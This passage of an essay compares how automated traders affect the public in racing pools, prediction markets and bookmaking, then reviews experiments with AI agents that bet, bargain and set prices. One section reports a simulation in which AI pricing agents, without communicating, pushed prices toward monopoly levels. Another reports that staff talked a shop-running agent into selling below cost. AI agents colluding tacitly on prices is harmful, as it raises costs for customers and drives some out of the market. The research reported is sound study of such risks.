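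*Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, a Bloomberg analysis by Silverman, Popper and Patino, covers about two million Polymarket accounts from the start of 2025 to April 2026. An account counts as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades on the days it was active or made at least 1,000 trades overall. As a group, the bots gained $131 million and the other accounts lost the same amount. More than 100,000 accounts lost at least $1,000, almost twice as many as gained that much. Most of the bots also lost money, and most of the group's profit went to 823 accounts that each made over $100,000.

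The 1,000-trade test is loose, since somebody who traded by hand about twice a day for the whole period would count as a bot. But it sorts accounts by how much they trade, not how much they win, so the result doesn't come from picking winners after the fact. A better-known figure does have that problem. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion and found that the top 1% of winners took 76.5% of the profits. Some of those winners were lucky, and the paper found only modest persistence in traders' monthly results. *Wisdom of a Few?* (LeCompte) summarizes a separate study of 1.72 million accounts, which classified 3.1% of them as skilled and found that 44% of those stayed skilled in later data.

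Nobody has measured exactly how much of the trading is automated, but a small share of accounts does most of the trading. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the largest 1% of accounts in its Polymarket data did 79.2% of the trading. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, found that 0.2% of users accounted for 78.7% of the volume on Kalshi's 2024 election markets. Each of these users made more than 5,000 trades in about a month, or over 150 a day, which would be hard to do by hand.

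These shares are much larger than the CAW teams' share of American racing, partly because a market maker is on one side of most trades on an exchange. They are also less reliable, because one person can own several accounts and some people trade with themselves to collect rewards (wash trading). Columbia University researchers warned that wash trading could make Polymarket look bigger than it is (Fortune, 2025).

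The public's loss per dollar traded is therefore hard to estimate. If accounts other than bots did a fifth of the $67 billion in trading, their $131 million loss was about 1% of what they traded. The two figures cover different periods, and the percentage would be higher if many of the trades were fake. Even twice that rate would be well below the 20% or more that horseplayers lose.

### Being right and still losing

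Bloomberg's definition of a bot comes from finance professor Joshua Della Vedova, who analyzed 222 million trades. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* reports his main findings that retail traders picked the right side 51.3% of the time but lost money, while automated traders were right 49.9% of the time and made $133 million.

A trader can pick winners more often and still earn less, because profit also depends on the price paid. Suppose one trader pays 50 cents for contracts that pay off 52% of the time, gaining an average of 2 cents on each. Another waits for more news and pays 85 cents for contracts that pay off 80% of the time, losing an average of 5 cents on each. In Della Vedova's data, bots bought an average of more than eight days before a contract settled, and casual traders about three days before. He attributes roughly 70% of the bots' advantage to this difference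 in timing.

Racing teams wait until the last few seconds to bet, because a pool doesn't lock in an early price as Polymarket does. Speed is useful in both cases, but a prediction-market user can refuse a bad price.

The rest of the bots' advantage comes from patience in placing orders. Akey and colleagues found that successful traders post offers at prices they choose and wait, while unsuccessful ones accept existing offers. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) examines a single day's trading in one Polymarket contract, which pays according to whether Bitcoin rises or falls over five minutes. Market makers gained $45,300 and retail traders lost $66,700. The persistent market makers earned 91% of their profit when the contracts settled, evidently because they had bought the winning side cheaply, and the rest from buying and selling beforehand.

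These short contracts also carry a risk similar to a late odds change. The payout depends on Bitcoin's price at one moment, so someone with a large position can profit by pushing that price in the last few seconds. By March 2026 people were trading $30–40 million a day in Polymarket's short cryptocurrency contracts, according to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026). The researchers found repeated bursts of Bitcoin trading on the exchange Binance just before contracts settled, according to Singapore Management University, where one of them works. They estimated that this moved about $1.28 million from ordinary users to sophisticated ones, and blamed the design of the contract.

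Heavy traders make prices more accurate, and on these markets the public can use those prices before the event. Crane and Strumpf scored forecasts of the 2024 presidential election by their average squared error, so lower scores are better. Four markets without tight betting limits scored 0.166 to 0.185, and three models based on polls scored 0.241 to 0.252. PredictIt, which caps each trader at $850 per contract, scored 0.219. This suggests that shutting out large traders makes prices less accurate. But the comparison covers only one election, and the markets had favored the eventual winner all along.

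In the same data, Kalshi users who made only one trade lost 55.9% of their money, while the 0.2% of users who traded most earned 1.5%. The one-time traders had put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. They would have made a large profit if she had won, so this figure, too, is weak evidence of their usual losses.

### How prediction markets pay for volume

Polymarket charged no trading fees until January 2026. It now charges the trader who accepts an offer but not the one who posted it. The fee on a political contract is 0.04 × *p* × (1 − *p*) dollars, where *p* is the price in dollars. At 50 cents that is 1 cent, or 2% of the stake. The fee on a cryptocurrency contract at the same price is 1.75 cents, or 3.5%. These rates are far below a racetrack's takeout of 16% or more, although a user who sells before the event may pay the fee twice.

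Polymarket returned 15% to 25% of the fees in each market to the traders who posted the offers, according to its *Maker Rebates Program*, which also announced a move to volume tiers on November 20, 2026. When the company extended fees to most of its markets in March, pineanalytics estimated in *Polymarket Fee Rollout* that it would collect $1.2 million a day, pay out over half of that in rebates and referral payments, and keep $573,000.

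Kalshi has come closer to copying the racing rebate. A program described in its 2024 filing paid members 0.5% to 1% of what they traded if they reached weekly volume targets. The program excluded professional market makers, who have separate agreements. A later program paid cash back for volume, capped at half a cent per contract (Kalshi, 2025). Market makers can instead bid in an auction, stating the least they would accept to keep offers available, according to Kalshi's *Liquidity Provider Program*.

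A market maker has to post prices that other customers can accept to earn such a payment, whereas a CAW team earns its rebate just by betting. The team's bets make the pool larger but don't offer anyone a firm price.

Polymarket introduced fees partly to curb the kind of speed race that occurs in stocks. Fast traders were profiting when its 15-minute cryptocurrency contracts lagged behind prices elsewhere. The company charged up to about 3.15% on a 50-cent contract, more than the typical profit on these trades, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets*. Like Hong Kong's idea of a higher takeout on late bets, the fee also falls on ordinary customers, who are more likely to accept an offer than to post one. They benefit only if market makers respond with better prices, and Polymarket has not shown that customers'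 losses fell.

American regulators have begun to look at these payments. On August 12, 2026, staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees Kalshi, issued an advisory on programs that reward market makers and trading volume (Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues, 2026, *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets*). The staff warned that some rewards could encourage wash trading (O'Boyle, 2026, *CFTC Says Some Prediction Market Incentive Programs Are 'Substantially Deficient'*). They also saw a conflict of interest when an exchange owns a market maker, because the exchange gains by setting terms that favor its own firm. The staff prefer short, fixed and transparent terms (Finance Magnates, *CFTC Puts Prediction-Market Rewards Under the Microscope*). Racing's rebates and most of its host fees are secret, and no national regulator reviews them.

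### Charging winners or turning them away

Betfair, a British betting exchange, has charged successful customers extra instead of paying them rebates. Its customers offer and accept odds among themselves, and Betfair takes a commission. In September 2008 it added a 20% premium charge for its most successful customers. In July 2011 it raised the top rate to 60% for people who had won more than £250,000 over their lifetimes, bet in over 1,000 markets and generated relatively little commission. According to Horse Racing Nation's *Betfair to charge big bettors more*, the exchange said this would protect smaller players.

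A milder Expert Fee replaced the charge in January 2025. Customers who win less than £25,000 over 52 weeks don't pay it. The rate is 20% on winnings between £25,000 and £100,000 and 40% above that, according to Racing Post's *Betfair to introduce new commission system for 2025*. A customer who staked £5 million in a year and won £50,000, a profit of 1%, would pay at most £10,000 through the new fee. A racing platform that paid an 8% rebate on the same stakes would add £400,000 to the profit.

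A rebate leads a team to bet more, whereas a charge on yearly profit still leaves a good bet worth making, so the customer may keep making it. The charge makes research less rewarding and may drive some professionals away, but Betfair keeps the money, so the people who lost to them don't get it back.

A bookmaker has a simpler reason to discourage winners, because he pays them himself. In 2025 Britain's Gambling Commission collected data on almost 15 million accounts at large online betting firms, and SBC News (2025) reported that the firms had restricted 643,779 of them, or about 4%. The most common restriction was a limit on stakes. Almost 60% of the limited accounts could bet no more than a tenth of what the customer wanted, according to Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures*. The regulator allows firms to restrict accounts in this way.

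In the same data, 46.78% of restricted accounts were in lifetime profit, compared with 25.42% of all active accounts, according to the law firm Wiggin. More than half of the restricted customers were losing or breaking even, so the firms either act before a customer has won much or restrict people for other reasons. Keen bettors run into these limits much more often than the 4% suggests. In a survey of almost 10,000 bettors, Racing Post's *Betting account restrictions on the rise* found that 31.9% had had an account restricted in the past year.

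Limits keep a bookmaker's ordinary customers from losing money to computer teams, but only about a quarter of the British accounts were in profit. On Polymarket, which has no such limits, about 31% of traders have made money since 2022, according to Charles Martineau, one of Akey's co-authors. The comparison is rough because the two groups bet on different things, but a bookmaker's margin can cost the public as much as skilled rivals do. Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows* points out that Polymarket's openness also attracts the professionals whom bookmakers reject.

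### Four features that make software costly to the public

Four features separate the markets where automated traders cost the public a lot from those where they cost little, and American racing has all four.

| Feature | US racing pools | Stock markets | Prediction markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers lose money as a group | Yes, about 20% of stakes | No, since shares pay a return over time | Yes, by the amount of the fees |
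| No guaranteed price | The payout can change until betting closes | Buyers can set a limit | Buyers can set a limit |
| Volume discounts for the strongest players | Large rebates | Tiny discounts on tiny fees | Small rebates, mostly for posting offers |
| Operator owns the fast channel | Several tracks own a CAW platform | Exchanges sell fast access | Regulators have warned about exchanges that own market makers |

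The most important difference between betting on horses and buying shares is that betting is a negative-sum game, in which customers as a group get back less than they put in. Someone who overpays 5 cents for $1,000 of shares still owns part of some companies and will probably come out ahead over the years. Horseplayers lose an average of about 20 cents on each dollar they bet, before any losses to more skilled bettors.

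A guaranteed price prevents late odds changes like the one on T O Elvis, but it isn't enough protection on its own. Prediction-market users know their price and still lose to bots.

Discounts matter more when the basic price is high. A stock exchange that charges a hundredth of a cent per share has little to give back, while a track with a 22% takeout can return more than half of it to a team.

Whether a market operator owns the fast channel probably matters less than it seems. Ownership gives the operator another reason to protect its fastest customers, but the income from their trading can be reason enough. Stock exchanges earn enough from selling speed to favor the status quo without owning trading firms. In racing, NYRA partly owns Elite but has still restricted the teams more than any other major track operator.

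## What experiments with AI agents add

A CAW team's software is built for one job. People choose its data, write its code and decide how much it may bet, and the work is slow. Benter needed about five person-years to find his first advantage. An AI agent starts with general abilities that its developer has already paid for. Its owner can ask it in plain English to sell a bicycle, hire a plumber or build a betting model, and it works out the steps itself.

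Skill that used to take years to acquire is therefore becoming easier to acquire. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested how much that skill is worth when AI agents bet, bargain and set prices.

### Agents at the racetrack

*JockeyBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 29 AI models could forecast 324 Japanese races from early 2024. Each model studied older races and wrote a prediction program, which submitted every horse's chances before the results were revealed. To keep the models from recalling the results, the researchers replaced names with codes and dates with day numbers. They also hid the betting odds.

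The table converts their scores into the average chance (the geometric mean) that each forecast would give the winner of a 14-horse race.

| Forecast | Average chance given to the winner |
|---|---|
| Equal chances | 7.1% |
| Logit model fitted to 20,730 races | 11.3% |
| Best AI-written program (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 12.1% |
| Closing odds | 15.2% |

Six of the 29 models beat the logit model, which used 18 hand-built variables and was closer to Bolton and Chapman's 1986 model than to Benter's. None came close to the accuracy of the public's odds. In simulated betting, every model lost money on average over five runs, and only 13 of the 145 runs made a profit. GPT-6 Astra did best, losing 3.2% of its bankroll. When it bet the same amount on every race, it lost 7.8% of its stakes, much less than the takeout of about 20%. But over 324 races, luck alone can move that figure by about eight points, so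 this isn't good evidence of an advantage.

The agents tended to bet on horses they had overrated, a problem Benter had described. One DeepSeek model gave its top picks an average 17.9% chance of winning, and 22.1% of them won. For the picks it bet on, it estimated 17.5%, but only 7.2% won.

Benter avoided this by blending his model's estimates with the public odds. When Xie and colleagues let agents see the odds, every model they tested settled on the market's price. Nobody has yet shown that an AI agent can add information to the public odds, as Benter's model did.

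### Agents in sports betting and prediction markets

Other experiments have had similar results, with one recent exception. In *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), five models bet on a simulated replay of the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The bookmakers' margin was about 5.3%, and the best model lost an average of 8%. Only three of the 25 runs made money.

In *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), AI models traded with real money. Six models started with $10,000 each on Kalshi in January 2026 and had lost between 16% and 31% by March 9. On Polymarket, where they began a month later and could search the whole exchange for opportunities, they lost an average of about 1%. Models that did more research did not perform better.

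Agents' predictions may also be too similar. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four models forecast all 104 matches. Their forecasts were similar and could not beat the betting market.

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) compared 94,453 forecasts by 18 models with the prices on Kalshi and Polymarket at the time. One co-author works for Kalshi's research arm. Three recent models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) were slightly more accurate than the market. With the right bet sizes, betting on their forecasts would have earned 27% to 39% on the money staked, assuming the bets didn't move prices. Most of the 18 models would have lost money.

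The right size depends on how far the agent disagrees with the market. Call the price of a $1 contract *q*, the agent's forecast *p* and the true chance *c*. If the agent buys 2 × (*p* − *q*) contracts, its expected profit is

(*c* − *q*)² − (*c* − *p*)² + (*p* − *q*)² − the cost of moving the price

The first two terms measure how much more accurate the agent is than the market, and the third grows with the gap between the agent's forecast and the market price. Suppose the price is 50 cents, the true chance is 60% and the agent's forecast is 90%. The agent is further from the truth than the market, so the first two terms add up to −8 cents. But the third is 16 cents, so on average the agent makes 8 cents on the 0.8 contracts it buys. It profits because it was right that the price was too low, even though it greatly overestimated by how much.

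Gu and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days. It made an 80% profit, or 24% without its three best and three worst trades, so a few trades made most of the profit. Trades from a $200 account also hardly move prices, whereas a betting team's bets move the odds in a pool.

### Agents that shop and bargain

Most people will use agents to buy and sell things rather than to gamble. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then bargained for them for a week without consulting them. Each person had $100 to spend. In the version whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

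Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | About two more with Opus |
| Price received by a seller | $2.68 more with Opus |
| Price paid by a buyer | $2.45 less with Opus |
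| Fairness rating of deals (4 is fair to both sides) | 4.05 with Opus, 4.06 with Haiku |

The average item sold for about $20, so the weaker model cost people 12% to 13% of the price. The estimate may be a little high, because Opus agents may have found better opportunities as well as bargaining harder. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no measurable difference.

People with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. Similarly, a year of betting is too short for a horseplayer to notice an extra loss of 2.5 points.

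But someone with a weaker agent can still gain from the trade. The same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. If the seller would have accepted $30, he gained $35 with Opus and $8 with Haiku, and the $27 difference went to the buyer. The deals that Haiku's users missed are a different kind of loss, because neither side gained anything.

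In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft simulation (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 restaurants or contractors. The customers' agents did well when the search tool gave them the three best matches, and some came close to the best possible result. When they had to search for themselves, they chose worse from longer lists. Going from three search results to 100 cut the customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

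The agents also tended to take the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. This gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If the offers are equally good, the customer loses nothing. But if sellers learn that the first offer usually wins, they have more reason to invest in speed, much as stock traders do, than in lower prices or better work. These models are at least a year old, and newer ones may be less likely to take the first offer.

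Agents can also lose money to people. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month, a trial it called *Project Vend*. Anthropic reported that the shop lost money and that staff talked the agent into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost. Newer models and better tools made the shop profitable in a second trial, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, but people could still manipulate the agent.

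### Agents that set prices

When agents work for sellers, customers can lose even if nobody outsmarts them. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) simulated a market in which four AI agents sold similar products that cost $1 to make. Competition should have held the price at about $1.33, while a monopolist would have charged $2.05. The agents could not communicate. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. Lee ran the simulation 20 times, for 200 rounds each.

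| Model used by all four sellers | Share of the possible monopoly gain they captured |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | None, because prices drifted above the monopoly level |

Lee used each company's cheapest model and set its reasoning as low as possible, so stronger models may behave differently. Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Gemini agents tended to raise the price, and rivals that undercut them by a few cents earned more.

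How a seller sets up its agent also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested agents in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that saw their rivals' past prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits and updated their pricing every 25 rounds moved toward the competitive price.

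Lee cites some evidence from real markets. Research on German gas stations found that profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), high prices that sellers reach without communicating are generally lawful, because collusion in the legal sense requires an agreement.

Racing is a poor guide to the danger of collusion, because betting teams don't set a price that they could raise together. If they colluded, they would bet less and the public would lose less to them, whereas shoppers pay more when sellers collude.

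### The four features in other markets

The comparison with stock and prediction markets identified four features that make trading software costly to the public. The table shows whether each feature is present in three settings where people may soon use agents. Labor platforms here are websites where clients hire contractors or freelancers.

| Feature | Consumer purchases | Financial trading | Labor platforms |
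|---|---|---|---|
| Customers lose money as a group | No, since buyers usually value what they buy above its price | Not in shares, but yes in prediction markets | No, since client and worker usually both gain |
| No guaranteed price | Rare, since buyers see the price before paying | Rare, since traders can set a limit | Sometimes, when a job grows after the quote |
| Volume discounts for the strongest players | Common for big buyers | Small, and mostly for posting offers | Possible for clients who hire often |
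| Operator owns the fast channel | Possible, where a marketplace supplies its own agents | Exchanges sell fast access | Possible, as in consumer purchases |

Racing is most like the prediction markets and least like ordinary shopping. Bansal and colleagues assumed that a customer values an order at twice its average price, so a $20 order is worth $40 to her and she gains $20. If her agent overpays by 12%, she pays $22.40 and still gains $17.60. A horseplayer who bets $20 loses $4 on average at a 20% takeout, or $4.50 when the teams take their share. A better agent would help both, but the shopper comes out ahead even without one.

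There are exceptions. An agent that orders the wrong thing can cost its owner the whole $20. If sellers' agents push prices up together, some customers stop buying. In Lee's simulation, nearly a quarter would buy nothing at the monopoly price, compared with less than 2% at the competitive price. Customers who stop buying are a closer parallel to bettors leaving the track than anything in Project Deal.

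Shopping also becomes more like racing when supply is fixed. If ten agents want the same underpriced bicycle, the fastest one gets it. The owners of the other nine agents miss a bargain but keep their money. Contractors competing for one job are in the same position. In Bansal and colleagues' contractor market, GPT-4.1 accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third offer 13% of the time, so a worker with a slow agent could lose jobs to a faster rival who was no better.

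Volume discounts do less damage outside betting. A betting rebate lowers other people's payouts, but a supermarket chain that gets a low price from a farmer doesn't reduce what a shopper gets for her money.

A marketplace could charge sellers for the chance to make the first offer, or run the shopping agent itself and steer it. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers learned, without any agreement between them, to exploit the biases of shopping agents. A marketplace that earned a commission on each sale and also supplied the buyer's agent would have a conflict of interest, like a racetrack that owns a CAW platform, and the buyer would find it hard to see.

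### Could agents close the gap?

One forecast is that cheap agents will give ordinary people the skill that only specialists used to have. Horseplayers have already started to use them. *Build your own AI harness racing machine learning betting model*, a March 2026 article by the columnist Brett Sturman, explains how to download a race card as a data file and have Claude turn it into a prediction model. His file for one night at the Meadowlands had more than 1,600 rows. He thought a motivated amateur could now build what used to take a team of developers months or years.

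Betting sites also offer free AI advice. A program called The Machine has published free picks on four New York sites since January 2026, according to US Trotting News' *The Machine's AI to Provide Free Analysis for Belmont Stakes Racing Festival* (2026). NYRA offers picks from Waigr, a company founded by Joe Appelbaum, a former head of the state's horsemen's association. TrueNicks' *NYRA Using Waigr to Put AI Technology in Patrons' Hands* describes a planned tool that would turn a $100 budget into about 30 tickets and later send them to the tote within NYRA's limit of six bets per second, a speed ordinary customers could then use.

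A pool operator has good reason to offer this help, because it gains if its customers last longer. TrueNicks' *Dollars and Sense* points out that a company that carries the risk of its customers' bets has no such motive.

The published results are limited. James Gazzale built a racing app with AI and tried it on 48 races during the 2026 Belmont festival. In *What Happened When I Vibe Coded a Horse Racing Betting App*, he reports that its top pick won eight races (16.7%) and that its top three picks included the winner in 25. He was encouraged, but betting favorites usually win about a third of races, which would be 16 of the 48. He also lists three winning pick 3 tickets, which cost $27 each and paid a little under $600 in total, but does not give an overall profit or loss. Sports Illustrated's *How ChatGPT Helped Me Turn $9 Into $3,044.51 Betting on Horse Racing* describes a single big win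 after mixed earlier results.

The other forecast is that the best models, data and access will stay with a few. Professionals can use the same tools. Edward Golden, founder of a well-known sports handicapping group, told InGame that "we're definitely using it" but would not say how. Sturman suspects, without proof, that the best harness racing syndicates also get information directly from drivers and trainers. Project Deal showed that a better model can win better terms from a weaker one. In JockeyBench, the gap between models was wide, and some did worse than guessing. A bettor with a team's exact model would still lack the team's rebate, so many of the team's profitable bets would lose money for him.

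The second forecast has more support so far when the goal is to beat the races. Agents have made a decent model almost free, but a decent model still loses to the odds and the takeout. The first forecast is more plausible when the goal is to lose less. By Green and colleagues' figures, American bettors lose more than twice as much per dollar on 30–1 shots as on even-money horses, so an agent that only persuaded its owner to switch from longshots to even-money horses could cut his losses by more than half.

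In ordinary trade, people may only need an agent as good as the other side's. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller faced a Haiku buyer and $18.63 when both sides had Opus. Everyone can have a good bargaining agent and still gain from trading.

Not everyone can have a winning betting agent at once. Suppose 500 customers use the same app, and it finds the underpriced horse in the earlier $100,000 pool. If each bets $20, their combined $10,000 lowers the payout so much that every ticket loses money on average, even though the app was right about the horse.
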